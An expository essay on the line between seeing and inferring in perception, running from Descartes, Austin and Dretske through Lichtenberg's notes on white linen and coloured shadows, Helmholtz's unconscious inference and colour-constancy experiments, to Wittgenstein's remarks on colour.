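# Seeing and Inferring in Perception, and How Far Reports of What Was Seen Can Be Trusted

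## What is meant by seeing and by inferring

Seeing and inferring are two ways of knowing what is around one, and much of the philosophy of perception concerns where seeing stops and inferring starts. Someone who says "there is a man in the street" may see the man in full view, or may see only a hat moving above a hedge and infer the man. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about how much of such a report comes from the senses and how much the speaker adds. Psychologists added theories of what happens between the eye and the report in the nineteenth century, and the question has recently come up again for AI models that take in a picture and answer in words. A more practical worry is how well whoever makes the report can tell the two apart.

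René Descartes gave the problem a form that philosophers still use. In the Second Meditation (1641) he considers a piece of wax that loses its smell, changes colour and shape, and melts when it is brought near a fire. Everyone agrees that the same wax remains. He argues that the senses therefore cannot have given him what he grasped so distinctly in the wax, and that he must have grasped it with his mind. Ordinary speech seems to contradict this, since people say that they see the wax, not that they judge it to be there from its colour and shape. Descartes replies that he would just as readily say he sees men crossing the street outside his window, although he sees only hats and coats, which could cover automatons, and judges that they are men.

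Perceptual experience is how things look, sound or feel to someone at a given moment, whatever they go on to believe. A perceptual judgement is a belief that someone forms about what is before them, based on perceiving it. If there were automatons under the coats, Descartes's experience would be the same but his judgement would be false. An inference is a step from one piece of information to another that it supports, and it is a step the person takes unless it is marked as unconscious. Descartes makes a fair case that he judges, but it is less clear that he infers, since he doesn't describe noticing hats and then concluding that there must be men.

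The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin thought that people spoke of evidence and inference in far more cases than those terms fit. In *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), he imagines someone who suspects that there is a pig about. Pig-like marks on the ground and buckets of pig food are evidence. But when the animal walks out and stands there, Austin holds, the person can just see that it is a pig, and this settles the question without adding to the evidence. Longworth (2020), in *Unsettling Questions*, adds that seeing that it is a pig is already a form of knowing, so the knowledge must come from something simpler, namely seeing the pig.

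According to *Austin on Perception* (1964), Austin held that there is no single answer to what people are doing when they perceive. In some cases, such as hearing, they can properly be said to infer from evidence and to infer wrongly, but not when the thing is right in front of them. Descartes would reply that he can be wrong about the men, and he seems right about that, because people do misidentify things in plain view. But a judgment can be open to error without resting on evidence, so the reply does not refute Austin's main point.

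Reading a gauge falls somewhere between inferring a pig's presence from marks on the ground and seeing the pig itself. In *Seeing and Knowing* (1969), the American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a driver can see that the fuel tank is empty by looking at the gauge, without seeing the tank. *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge* (Nola, 1986) sets out Dretske's analysis with a small amendment from Frank Jackson. The analysis starts with seeing an object, which requires only telling it apart from its surroundings by sight, so a dog, a baby and an astronomer can all see the sun. Dretske divided seeing that something is so into two grades, primary and secondary.

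A person primarily sees that *a* is *A* if:

- *a* is in fact *A*, and the person sees *a*;
- under the conditions, *a* would not look the way it does unless it were *A*;
- the person, believing this about the conditions, takes *a* to be *A*.

A person secondarily sees that *b* is *B* if:

- *b* is in fact *B*, and the person believes it;
- the person primarily sees that some other thing *a* is *A*;
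- in the circumstances, the belief that *a* is *A* is a sufficient ground for claiming to know that *b* is *B*, and the person believes that it is.

A driver checking her fuel gauge primarily sees that the needle is at zero and secondarily sees that the tank is empty. A passenger may see the needle just as well and be able to read the dial, but if he does not believe that a zero reading is enough to show that the tank is empty, he does not see that it is empty. The driver can see that the tank is empty without having thought about the float in the tank or the charge in the battery.

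Dretske's later essay *What We See* draws the lines a little differently, distinguishing the objects, properties and facts that people see. Suppose a gardener and a novice look at the same daffodil from the same angle. Dretske holds that they have exactly the same experience, although only the gardener sees the fact that it is a daffodil. He warns against moving from "I cannot be certain that this is an apple" to "I do not see an apple", which treats ignorance as a sort of blindness. Descartes comes close to this mistake when he looks at the coats outside his window. If there are men under the coats, he sees men, as one ordinarily sees anyone who is dressed, though he may not see the fact that they are men.

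### Four questions in one

"Did you see it or infer it?" can be a question about how it felt. When Descartes looks into the street, he seems just to see men, and only on reflection does he find that he has made a judgement. Working out from footprints that somebody has gone by often feels quite different.

Whether something was seen or inferred can also be a question about what justifies the belief, as in Austin's example of the pig. Someone who has only the marks on the ground bases the belief on other things they know and could list, while someone looking at the pig has no such list and does not need one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* separates this question from whether a judgement amounts to seeing, because the old problem of whether we know anything about the external world concerns whether our judgements about it are or could be justified.

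Another question is whether the processing that produced the belief involved inference. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, held that perception itself comes about by what he called unconscious inference, in which sense signals lead to a perception as premises lead to a conclusion, without the person's knowledge. If he was right, seeing the pig involves some inference, as reading the marks does. Austin's argument does not bear on this, because he was talking about what a person could be asked to produce as evidence, and nobody can produce the workings of their own visual system.

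Last, one may be asking what the person reporting is entitled to claim, and usage varies on this. Dretske held that a traffic officer can see that a driver was speeding from the length of the tyre marks, long after the driver has gone. *The Scope of Perceptual Knowledge* reserves the primary sense of perceptual knowledge for cases in which whoever perceives that something is so also perceives the thing itself. The dispute is partly about words, since the same paper does not object to the looser usage. But the looser usage is very broad. Robert Millikan claimed in his Nobel lecture that whoever had watched his oil-drop experiment had literally seen the electron. Nola can make sense of something close to that, namely that Millikan secondarily saw that an electron had hopped onto a drop by primarily seeing the drop change its motion. A listener who took "seen" in the stricter sense would misunderstand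 what had been in view.

The four answers need not agree. Suppose a driver glances at her fuel gauge and believes that the tank is empty. It feels like seeing, and she notices no gap between the needle being down and the tank being empty. Her justification still includes a step, because the reading supports her belief only if the gauge works, and she would drop the belief if she learned that the gauge had jammed. How her mind arrived at the belief is a question for psychology. A habit that ties needle positions to fuel levels may have produced it without anything resembling a premise. As for her report, Dretske allows her to claim that she sees that the tank is empty, but not that she sees the tank.

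Suppose the gauge jammed at zero last week and the tank happens to be empty anyway. The driver's glance feels the same and involves the same processing, and she is just as reasonable as before, since she has had no cause for suspicion. But the reading is no longer sufficient ground for knowing anything about the tank, so on Nola's version of the analysis she does not see that it is empty. If she reports that she saw it was empty, her report is false because of a fault she could not have noticed by looking harder.

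The word "direct", common in this literature, is similarly ambiguous. PhilPapers' *Direct and Indirect Perception* describes one conception on which perceiving something indirectly means perceiving it in virtue of perceiving something else, and another on which it means being aware of the thing by inference from a prior awareness of something else. The driver's awareness that the tank is empty plainly depends on her perceiving the needle. It is much harder to establish whether she took a step of inference, and her own report may not settle it.

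### Whether the person can tell

Longworth argues that someone can know something by seeing it without knowing that seeing is how they know it. Recognising a pig by sight takes one ability, recognising that one knows and that one sees takes others, and a creature could have the first without the rest. Adult humans normally have them all, but there is no reason to expect the others to work every time the pig-recognising ability does.

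Longworth then also grants his opponent, for the sake of argument, that whenever people come to believe by looking that there is a pig, they also come to believe that they know it by seeing. Sometimes they will be looking at something that merely resembles a pig, and nearly the same process will produce the same two beliefs, both false. So even when they do see a pig, their belief "I know this by seeing" could easily have been false. He adds a principle from Timothy Williamson, called safety, which says that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would also be right in closely similar cases where they believe much the same thing on much the same basis. By that standard, a person can be right that there is a pig, and right that they saw it, without knowing that they saw it.

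A philosopher who rejects safety can reject the argument's last step. The argument also doesn't show how often people are wrong about the source of their knowledge. But it undermines the assumption that people who know something by sight automatically know how they know it.

If the person is not the final authority, someone else needs a way to check, and Dretske proposes one. An experimenter shows a viewer thirteen grey balls for a second or two, and then twelve. The viewer may well not notice that the number has changed. But if any of the thirteen had been black, the viewer would have spotted it at once, so Dretske reasons that the viewer must have seen each of them. The experimenter therefore knows, though the viewer does not, that the experience of thirteen was richer than the experience of twelve. The argument is weakest where it moves from picking up information to consciously seeing.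 People with blindsight, a condition in which damage to the brain's visual areas removes conscious sight from part of the field, can guess correctly about things they deny seeing. Dretske answers that his viewer was not guessing. That is plausible for grey balls, but it relies again on the viewer's own report, since we learn partly from the viewer whether an answer was a guess.

### What an experience presents

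Philosophers disagree about whether experience and judgement are different sorts of thing, though this report has so far treated them as such. The disagreement is about content. The content of an experience is what it presents as being so, and what would have to be true for it to be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares it to the contents of a newspaper story, as opposed to the contents of a bucket. If a red fish looks blue to someone, it is natural to say that the experience is inaccurate, and that it would be accurate only if the fish were blue.

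One family of theories treats experience as a kind of belief, or something close to it. David Armstrong and George Pitcher identified having an experience with being disposed to form certain beliefs. Kathrin Glüer identifies it with a belief about how things look, which makes known illusions less of a problem for her theory than for the others. But a disposition to believe is not enough for experience. A deaf person whose friend tells them there is music next door is disposed to believe it but does not experience any music, so the disposition must come from the senses.

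John Searle and Susanna Siegel hold that experience has its own content, distinct from belief. On this view, an experience can be accurate or inaccurate, as a belief can, whether or not the person believes what it presents. Schellenberg, in *In Defense of Perceptual Content*, defends a strong form of the view, on which representing the environment is part of what makes a state a perception.

Charles Travis and Bill Brewer deny that experience has content. In their view, to see a lavender bush is to stand in a certain relation to it. The bush itself is part of the experience, and a bush is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Siegel says that Brewer and John McDowell argue that only such a relation could explain how perception lets us think and know about particular things.

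If the coats Descartes saw from his window covered automatons instead of men, the three views would differ over where the mistake lay. For Armstrong, experience and judgement are so closely bound that the mistake can hardly belong to one alone. Searle and Siegel can allow that the experience was accurate about hats, coats and movement while the judgement about men was false. For Travis, only the judgement could be false.

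### Travis's argument from looks

In *The Silence of the Senses*, Travis (2004) argues that his opponents, who hold that experience represents things as so, need an experience to have a face value that the perceiver can accept or reject. The perceiver must therefore be able to tell what that face value is, and the obvious place to find it is in how things look. Travis argues that looks cannot supply it, because there are two kinds of talk about looks and neither identifies a face value.

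Travis distinguishes two kinds of talk about how things look. The first is comparison, as when Pia looks like her sister. Austin's pig looks like a pig, but it also looks like a well-made wax pig and, from far enough away, perhaps like a peccary. Nothing in how it looks determines which of these it must be for the experience to be correct. The second kind, as in "it looks as if the pig has got out", does have a definite content, but one can say this because the gate is open and the sty is empty, so the content comes from the speaker's judgement about the facts. Since neither kind gives vision a single content of its own, Travis concludes that the senses are silent, or in Austin's word "dumb". If you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner and take them to be having an affair, you see Sid, Pia and their hands, but the affair is your own judgement.

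The standard reply is that Travis has left out a kind of look. When a red fish looks blue, "looks blue" describes how the fish appears at that moment, without comparing it with other things or weighing evidence. That appearance is either accurate or inaccurate, because the fish either is that colour or is not. The experience seems wrong even if the perceiver knows about the odd lighting and is not deceived. On this reply, an experience has content if the world looks some way to the person having it.

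Travis denies that any such use of "looks" fixes what an experience represents. Raleigh agrees in *Phenomenology without Representation*, arguing that neither the world's looking some way to someone nor the fact that experiences mislead us entails by itself that anything has been represented. A car in the driveway can mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is home, but the car is not inaccurate. *Perception*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book in which Travis revised the paper, also warns against treating the dispute as one about English. According to the review, Alex Byrne and Siegel read Travis as complaining that no sense of the word captures visual content, but his subject was what visual appearances are and what they can justify.

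The same review raises another possibility, that experiences do have content but the perceiver cannot always tell what it is. This would reject Travis's demand, but people would then lose some of their authority over what their own experience presented to them, which matters for anyone who relies on their reports.

The standard reply seems strongest for colours, shapes and positions, where it is hard to give up the sense that an appearance can be wrong by itself. It is much weaker for pigs, and weaker still for love affairs. Even with colour, it is not always clear which look counts. A brown table in uneven light looks brown all over, but a painter would need several paints to paint it accurately.

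## Lichtenberg on white linen at dusk

A white shirt raises the same problem as the brown table. It sends much less light to the eye in the evening than at noon, and redder light at sunset than under a clear sky, but people call it white all day. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg (1742–1799), a physicist at Göttingen now better known for his aphorisms, thought people were mistaking a conclusion for a sensation.

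In a note printed under the heading *Ueber das Licht* ("On Light"), Lichtenberg starts from the usual definition of a white body as one that reflects all colours. This assumes that the light falling on it contains all the colours in the right proportion. He asks where anyone could expect such light, except perhaps in the purest sunshine at the highest point on earth. He concludes that we never see a white body even in sunlight, and still less in shade or under a cloudy sky.

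Yet people know what they mean by white. Lichtenberg explains that we always correct our sensations by inferences, and that we learn to do this so early that it becomes second nature and "we believe we sense what is really an inference". For example, he always takes linen that someone is wearing to be very white, because of the wearer, the way the cloth folds and so on. He does so even on a dull day or in the red light of dawn or dusk, when it certainly is not. "It is merely inferred," he writes, "and so with all colours."

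A few notes later, Lichtenberg compares white with parallel lines. He says we do not see drawn parallel lines as parallel unless they lie on a sphere with the eye at its centre. White would then be something we understand and attribute to things all the time, although we never quite see it. Ludwig Wittgenstein later disputed what Lichtenberg says about pure white.

The note appeared after Lichtenberg's death, in the ninth volume of his *Vermischte Schriften* ("Miscellaneous Writings"), which Heinrich Dieterich published in Göttingen in 1806. In a foreword of July 1805, the editors, Friedrich Kries and Lichtenberg's brother Ludwig Christian, explain that they gathered unprinted remarks from Lichtenberg's diaries and sorted them under their own headings. They give no date for this note, and notes printed side by side may come from different years.

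### Coloured shadows and the letters to Goethe

Lichtenberg came to the question through coloured shadows, which anyone can make at dusk with a candle, a window and a sheet of white paper. A pencil standing on the paper casts two shadows. The one where it blocks the candle is lit only by daylight and looks blue, and the one where it blocks the window is lit only by candlelight and looks yellow. The blue is puzzling because the same daylight seems colourless on the paper when no candle is lit.

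Lichtenberg begins his note by saying he still believes that much of the answer depends on what we call white. This is plausible because the candle makes the whole sheet yellowish, and if people take the sheet for white anyway, a patch that is closer to true white will seem blue by comparison. He does not claim to have solved the problem, and in a neighbouring note he suspects that the optics of his day may not be enough to solve it.

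Johann Wolfgang von Goethe, who had heard Lichtenberg lecture in 1783, was working on a theory of colour opposed to Newton's when he sent Lichtenberg an essay on coloured shadows in August 1793. Lichtenberg replied on 7 October with eight and a half closely written pages, parts of which are reprinted in Mnich's *Lichtenbergs Sprache der Höflichkeit*. Lichtenberg praises the essay warmly but says that he cannot yet accept its theory without restriction. He also points out that when we look through a red glass for a long time and then take it away, things appear greenish for a moment, and that after a green glass they appear reddish. Olaf Müller, in a chapter of Engel's *Wissenschaft in Korrespondenzen* (2019), credits the letter with helping Goethe to see how much our eyes contribute to coloured shadows.

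Goethe replied on 23 October that Lichtenberg's remarks on white seemed to follow Newton's theory that white arises from combined colours. Goethe rejected that theory, and in December he sent a further essay attacking Newton's claim that a mixture of coloured powders can make white. Lichtenberg read it the following April, told a friend that it was somewhat daring but ingenious, and promised Goethe comments that he never sent. In 1810 Goethe complained that Lichtenberg had stopped answering once pressed about "the disgusting Newtonian white". Müller finds no sign of annoyance in the letters, which continued until 1796, and thinks illness and overwork are enough to explain the silence.

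The exchange also gives a rough date for the argument about linen. In the notes around that argument, Lichtenberg mentions Goethe's ideas and a French book on coloured shadows that he also recommended in the October letter, so he probably wrote the notes around that time or later.

Goethe was right that Lichtenberg's definition of white is Newtonian, but the argument about linen depends very little on Newton's theory. It requires only that linen sends different light to the eye at noon and at dusk, and that people call it white at both times. Goethe had no reason to deny either premise.

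Painters would be a natural test of Lichtenberg's claim, since a painter who wants to show a shirt at sunset has to choose paints that match how it looks in that light. Lichtenberg does not mention painters in his notes on light, but the naturalist Franz von Paula Schrank does in a lecture on coloured shadows to the Bavarian academy. He says that painters alone seem always to have paid some attention to these shadows, because they are used to giving fair faces blue shadows. His remark is reasonable evidence that some painters had noticed the blue, but poor evidence that painters in general see the light itself where other people see the shirt or the face, because a pupil can learn to paint shadows blue by copying a teacher. Psychologists have since tested painters directly.

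### Equal light from white and grey

The Newton experiment that Goethe attacked in his December essay demonstrates Lichtenberg's point well. In the *Opticks* (1704), Newton describes mixing coloured powders and getting a grey. Müller notes that modern optics supports Goethe here, because pigments do not mix the way coloured lights do. But Newton then spread the grey powder on the floor in full sun, with white paper beside it in the shade, and stood too far away to make out the grains. The powder looked intensely white. When a friend came to the door, Newton asked him, before explaining anything, which of the two whites was better. The friend said that both were good whites and that he could not tell which was best.

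The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that white linen reflects 90 per cent of the light that falls on it and a grey card 30 per cent. The linen lies in a dim corner where the illumination is 10 lux (the lux is a unit for the light falling on a surface), and the card lies nearer the window at 30 lux. For matt surfaces, the light that reaches the eye is proportional to reflectance times illumination:

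- linen: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- card: 0.30 × 30 = 9

If the light has the same mixture of colours in both places, the eye receives the same light from each. A black cloth that reflected 5 per cent would match both at 180 lux. A person who says "that is white" is making a claim about reflectance, but the eye receives only the product of reflectance and illumination, and the person cannot separate the two by looking at the patch alone.

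Nearby objects make it much easier to tell linen from card. A dark coat that reflects 9 per cent of the light sends back 0.9 when it is next to the linen, a tenth of what the linen does. Tripling the illumination triples both figures, so the ratio stays the same. Beside the grey card at 30 lux, the same coat sends back 2.7, almost a third of the card's 9. A viewer can therefore tell linen from card by comparing each with the coat, as long as the same light falls on both things compared. Newton's powder and paper lay side by side but in different light, and from that distance his friend could see little evidence of the difference in lighting.

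Even when two surfaces are in the same light, comparing them gives only the ratio of the light they reflect. Linen that reflects 90 per cent beside a coat that reflects 9 per cent gives a ratio of ten to one, and so does a grey shirt that reflects 30 per cent beside a coat that reflects 3 per cent. Judging from the ratio that the linen is white requires a further assumption, such as that the lightest thing in view is white.

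Lichtenberg mentions the folds in the cloth and the person wearing it, which help in very different ways. Anyone who looks at the cloth can see the folds, whose bright and dark sides show where the light is coming from. The wearer helps only those who know what such people usually wear. Lichtenberg might have a fair claim to have seen that the linen was white if he relied on the folds, but relying on what gentlemen wear would put him much closer to Austin's man, whose only evidence is the buckets of pig food.

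### What Lichtenberg takes for granted

Lichtenberg says that linen at dusk is certainly not white, but this contradicts his own definition of a white body as one that reflects all colours equally. Linen keeps this capacity whatever the light, so clean linen is still at least nearly white at dusk, even though the light it sends to the eye is not white.

He could accept this correction and still insist that we never sense white. But he would need a further premise, which he does not argue for, that our sensation of a thing always matches the light coming from it. On that premise, if the light is reddish, the sensation must be reddish too, and whatever makes us say "white" must come afterwards.

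His remark about the red glass gives a reason to doubt it. If things look greenish after someone looks through a red glass, the eye must have become less responsive to red while the glass was in place. This is adaptation, a change in how things look after long exposure to one kind of stimulus. Someone who has spent half an hour in the light of a red sunset will have partly adapted to it, so the linen may look whiter to them than the light alone would suggest, even if they infer nothing. Lichtenberg calls the effect of the red glass remarkable and thinks it favours Leonhard Euler's theory of light over Newton's, but he does not connect it with the linen.

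He also had few ways to check. In another of these notes, he asks whether light changes colour with distance from its source, and sees no way to find out, because "there is no instrument for recognising colours". Anyone comparing the light from the linen with the sensation of it had to judge both with the same eyes. A modern photometer measures the light separately, so an experimenter can now say how far a person's report departs from it.

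Psychologists use the term "colour constancy" for the tendency of a thing to keep its apparent colour while the light from it changes. They also speak of shape constancy and size constancy. The term is neutral about the cause, which could be adaptation, comparison between neighbouring areas, or inference, as Lichtenberg supposed.

### Unconscious inference

Helmholtz developed Lichtenberg's idea into a general theory of perception. In the third part of his *Handbook of Physiological Optics* (1867), he treats sensations as signs that we learn to interpret from experience. His main rule is that we seem to see whatever would normally have to be there to produce the same effect on our nerves. If someone presses on the outer corner of a closed eye, they see a patch of light towards the nose. Light that excites that part of the retina usually comes from the direction of the nose, so the patch seems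 to be there even though no light has entered the eye.

Helmholtz compared this with an astronomer calculating a star's distance by using views of it from different points in the earth's orbit. Unlike the astronomer, who knows optics and reasons deliberately, ordinary perceivers know no optics and notice no reasoning. But the result is of the same kind, and Helmholtz thought this similarity was enough to justify speaking of unconscious inferences. Colour fits this account easily. We care about colours mostly because they help us recognise things, so when we look at linen we learn to discount the light and attend to the cloth.

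Helmholtz and Lichtenberg agree that experience teaches us to make this inference, and that we then fail to notice we are making it. Helmholtz's version is easier to defend because he can explain why nobody remembers learning to do it, since nobody went through the steps knowingly. He also explains the errors we make in unusual conditions, when we seem to see the normal cause of a sensation even though it is absent.

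The obvious objection is that nobody performs such an inference. When people infer in the ordinary sense, they can usually state their grounds, and they give up the conclusion if one of those grounds fails, as the driver would if she learned that her fuel gauge had jammed. But someone who presses on their eye still sees a light by their nose, even though they know there is none.

In 1929 the psychologist Adhémar Gelb found another case in which knowing the truth did not change how a thing looked. He hung a black disc in a dim room and lit it with a concealed lamp whose beam fell on nothing else. The disc looked white or pale grey. When he held a slip of white paper in the beam just in front of it, the disc at once looked black. When he took the paper away, the disc looked white again, although the viewer now knew that it was black and that a lamp was shining on it. If the visual system was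 inferring the disc's colour, it did so without using the most relevant thing the viewer knew.

The arithmetic used for the linen can also describe Gelb's result. When the disc is alone, it is by far the brightest thing in view, and something in the visual system treats the brightest thing as white. The slip of paper is brighter still, so when it is added it becomes the standard, and the disc looks black. A fairly simple mechanism for comparing neighbours would do this and, like a thermostat, would need no premises.

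Helmholtz knew that we cannot shake off such conclusions at will, but he thought they still resembled inferences in their results. He has a point, because the light coming from the linen does not determine what fraction of the light falling on it the linen reflects. Any process that arrives at "white" must therefore rely on something else as well, and it will be wrong whenever that does not hold. A mechanism that treats the brightest thing as white behaves as if it had assumed that the brightest thing is white, but this does not show that it made the assumption. Arthur Schopenhauer had already held that in perception the understanding passes from an effect in the sense organs to its cause, without any reasoning from concepts or judgements. In 1878 Helmholtz wrote that he had been avoiding the phrase "unconscious inference" so that people would not confuse his idea with Schopenhauer's, though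 he did not give up the idea itself.

The objection works more clearly against Lichtenberg's wording than against Helmholtz's theory. Lichtenberg says that *we* correct our sensations, which suggests that a person who reports seeing white linen is presenting their own conclusion as something they sensed. But if a mechanism that the person can neither inspect nor overrule makes the correction, they have drawn no conclusion. When they say "I see that it is white", they are then not mistaken about where their belief came from, though they may still be wrong about the cloth.

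Lichtenberg did think of one way to test what such an inference can do. The moon looks larger near the horizon, which he attributed to a false inference. He asked whether its details also become clearer there, so that one could make out things on the moon, or a spot on the setting sun, that were invisible when the moon or sun was higher. He gave no answer, but it is probably no, because a conclusion about size can change how big the moon seems but cannot supply detail that the eye did not pick up. The question is still a good one, because it can be tested by what people can do as well as by what they say.

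### Matching the hue or matching the paper

Helmholtz thought we attend to the cloth and overlook the light. In 1986 Lawrence Arend and Adam Reeves tested whether people can attend to either one when asked. They showed two displays side by side on a computer screen, each resembling an arrangement of coloured papers. One appeared under a standard light like average daylight (6,500 kelvin), and the other under a yellower light (4,000 kelvin) or a bluer one (10,000 kelvin). The observer adjusted a patch in the second display until it matched the corresponding patch in the first. Some displays surrounded the patch with a single colour, and others with many, as in a Mondrian painting.

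Under one instruction, observers had to match the hue and saturation of the patches. Under the other, they had to make the patch look as if it had been cut from the same piece of paper. For example, suppose an observer sees the linen at 10 lux and can choose the reflectance of a patch at 30 lux. Someone who matched the light alone would choose 30 per cent, and someone who matched the material would choose 90. Experimenters often put such results on a scale from 0, for matching only the light, to 1, for allowing completely for the illumination. On a simple version of the scale, a choice of 60 per cent would score 0.5.

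Arend and Reeves tested only three observers, using displays in which the difference in illumination was always visible. When the observers matched hue and saturation, they showed little constancy, and their settings stayed fairly close to a match of the light itself. When they matched the paper in the same displays, two of the three showed approximate constancy. Arend and Reeves concluded that comparison between neighbouring colours, without time for the eye to adapt, changes hues too little to keep them constant.

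Lichtenberg might have welcomed this result, since the sensation seems to follow the light and people then seem to infer which paper they are looking at. But he held that we can no longer tell the inference from the sensation. These observers gave one answer when asked about hue and another when asked about paper, so they were not simply confusing the two.

Another possible explanation is that the observers saw both the colour of the papers and the colour of the light the whole time, and the instructions determined which they attended to. A white wall with a shadow across it looks white all over, and it also looks darker on one side. People can comment on either without feeling that they inferred it. On this account, neither match shows everything the observers saw, because they saw both colours.

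Ana Radonjić and David Brainard (2016) set out to discover what instructions change. They assigned people with no background in the subject to four groups and asked them to go by:

- colour, without further explanation;
- the light reaching the eye;
- the reflectance that the surface actually had;
- the reflectance that it appeared to have.

Each group did two tasks. In one, they adjusted a patch, as Arend and Reeves's observers had. In the other, they chose between alternatives, and the experimenters inferred the match from many choices. Radonjić and Brainard ran the whole design twice, once with simplified displays and once with more natural-looking scenes.

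With the simplified displays, the instructions made a large difference. People who went by colour or by the light reaching the eye showed low constancy and agreed closely with one another, and their adjustments were consistent with their choices. People who went by reflectance, whether actual or apparent, showed high constancy on average, but they differed widely among themselves, and their adjustments were not consistent with their choices. In the choosing task, some of them also showed increasing constancy from one session to the next. The pattern was similar with the more natural scenes, but the instructions mattered less.

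Radonjić and Brainard conclude that the groups asked about colour or light relied mainly on how the colours looked, while those asked about reflectance reasoned explicitly about the illumination. The spread between people is good evidence for this. If everyone had just attended to a surface colour they could already see, they would probably have agreed about it roughly as well as they agreed about hue, and given the same answer in both tasks. Differences in method and improvement with practice are less surprising if people were working out the answer.

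Their evidence does not rule out the attention account, because attending to an unfamiliar aspect of what one sees can also take practice, just as it can take practice to hear the viola in a string quartet. A flat display on a screen is also a poor substitute for a shirt at dusk. It has no folds and no wearer, and the viewer has not spent the last half-hour in the same light. The instructions mattered less with the more natural scenes, so people looking at real linen may reason less than people looking at simplified displays.

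Several processes therefore probably contribute to calling the linen white. Adaptation and comparison with nearby things make it look whiter than the light reaching the eye would suggest, and this happens without any effort by the person, who cannot undo it. If asked whether the cloth is really white or only pale grey, the person may begin to reason about the sunset, the laundry and the owner. This is inference in the ordinary sense, and people can usually say that they are doing it. There may well also be intermediate cases, in which knowing that the cloth is a shirt has helped someone to call it white without their noticing. Lichtenberg thought this happened every time. Asking people would not reveal these cases. One would have to show them the same cloth in the same light, with the folds and the wearer hidden, and find out whether they still called it white.

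## Wittgenstein on pure white and on colour in photographs

Near the end of his life, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote notes on colour that were published after his death as *Bemerkungen über die Farben* (1977), known in English as *Remarks on Colour*. In Part I, remark 3 (I.3), he reports Lichtenberg as saying that only a few people have ever seen pure white. He asks whether most people therefore use the word wrongly, and how Lichtenberg learned the right use. He answers that Lichtenberg constructed an ideal use from the ordinary one. He adds that the ideal use is not better, only refined in a certain direction, with something carried to extremes.

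It is harder for Lichtenberg to explain how he learned the word. He presumably learned "white" as other children do, from people who pointed to snow, milk and linen. If none of those things was white, nobody ever taught him the word. He could later recognise "reflects all colours" as a definition of white only because he already knew roughly which things were white. Wittgenstein does not reject the ideal use, though. In I.4 he says we can learn something from it about how we actually use the word, much as a carpenter who thinks about perfectly parallel lines might be reminded that "parallel" usually means parallel enough for the job.

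In remark I.5, Wittgenstein applies this to a sheet of paper. Someone calls the sheet pure white, but it looks grey when snow is held beside it. Wittgenstein says that the person would still be right to call it white, and not light grey, in its normal surroundings. In a laboratory, the person might use a more refined concept of white, just as he might use a more refined concept of the exact time. Suppose that the paper reflects 80 per cent of the light and the snow 95, and that a laboratory reserves "white" for anything above 90. The laboratory would call the paper grey, but this would not show that people who ask for white paper are making a mistake, just as people are not mistaken when they say that a train left at noon if it left half a second later.

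Lichtenberg thought that people sense something short of white but say "white", so he needed an inference to take them from one to the other. If calling something white never meant that it was perfectly white, that inference isn't needed. People use the word to ask for a shirt or to order paint, and it would be little help if it stopped applying to the shirt whenever the light changed in the evening. Lagerspetz, in *The colours of things and the metaphysics of colour samples*, imagines a person who uses colour words only for the light that reaches the eye. This person would call white things red in red light, and would not call red things properly red in shadow. The person's eyes could be normal, but colour would be much less use to them for recognising things.

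Much depends on what "normal surroundings" means. Gelb's black disc, lit by a concealed lamp, looked white until he held a slip of white paper in front of it, and nobody would say that it had been white in its surroundings. Wittgenstein can reply that surroundings with a concealed lamp are not normal. But Lagerspetz points out that good light, in this sense, is light that lets the real colours show, so people can recognise it only if they can already tell real colours from apparent ones. This does not support Lichtenberg's view, since people agree well enough about when to take a cloth to the window to check its colour. But it does mean that anyone who calls the paper white is assuming something about the light, and I.5 leaves open whether this amounts to an inference.

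### White in poor light and in a painting

The linen at dusk is also a harder case than the paper. The paper only falls short of an ideal, whereas the light from the linen also changes. Wittgenstein comes closer to the linen case in I.49, where he says that two places around him may look the same colour in one sense, while in another sense one looks white and the other grey. In one context the colour is white in poor light, and in another it is grey in good light. This fits the linen at 10 lux and the grey card at 30, which send the eye equal light. He adds that these are statements about the concepts "white" and "grey". He may mean that measuring the light from a surface does not fully describe how the surface looks, because "white in poor light" is itself a way for something to look.

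He makes the same point in I.50 about a bucket with glossy white paint. He says it would be absurd to call the bucket grey, or to say that he really sees a light grey. Yet the highlight on it is far lighter than the rest, and one part faces the light while another turns away, without seeming to differ in colour. He stresses that he means how the bucket appears, not only how it is. Lichtenberg would have said that he senses several greys and infers a single white, which Wittgenstein denies. Wittgenstein fairly reports what most people would say, but this is a weak argument because Lichtenberg already granted that people say it.

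In Remark I.2, which Wittgenstein credits to Goethe, a piece of white paper in a painting gets its brightness from the blue sky, and the sky is lighter than the paper. In another sense blue is the darker colour and white the lighter, and on the palette white is the lightest of all. Both statements can be true because "lighter" has two uses, which he separates in I.1. In one, we report that a certain object is lighter than another, which may be true today and false tomorrow. In the other, we state how two shades are related, which does not change with time. He compares the first with finding which of two rods is longer, and the second with finding which of two numbers is greater.

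A photometer could settle whether the painted sky is lighter than the painted paper. But no measurement could show that white is darker than navy blue, because people would refuse to call a shade "white" if it were darker than navy. Roughly, a question is about concepts when its answer helps fix what counts as white, so that any measurement of white things already relies on it. In I.32 Wittgenstein says that people often use sentences on the border between logic and experience, so that the same sentence sometimes expresses a rule and sometimes reports a finding. One such sentence, which he wrote with a question mark at the start of Part III, is that white must be the lightest colour in a picture. Lugg (2025), in *Wittgenstein on Colour, 1916–1950*, notes that Wittgenstein partly withdrew this at III.57, where he limits it to a flat pattern of coloured patches.

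### Why there is no transparent white

Pure white comes up almost at the start of the published book, but it was probably not what made Wittgenstein return to colour. In January 1950 he was rereading Goethe's *Theory of Colours*, and on 22 January he told his friend Rush Rhees that he had written "some weak remarks". In *When and why was Remarks on Colour written*, Lugg identifies these with the opening of what is now Part II, where the first puzzle is why there can be no clear, transparent white. Wittgenstein wrote the first 130 remarks of Part III after returning to England in March and added 220 more later. Part I is a selection from Part III with some new remarks. Elizabeth Anscombe, who edited the book, dated Part I to March 1951, a month before he died, while Lugg prefers the autumn of 1950.

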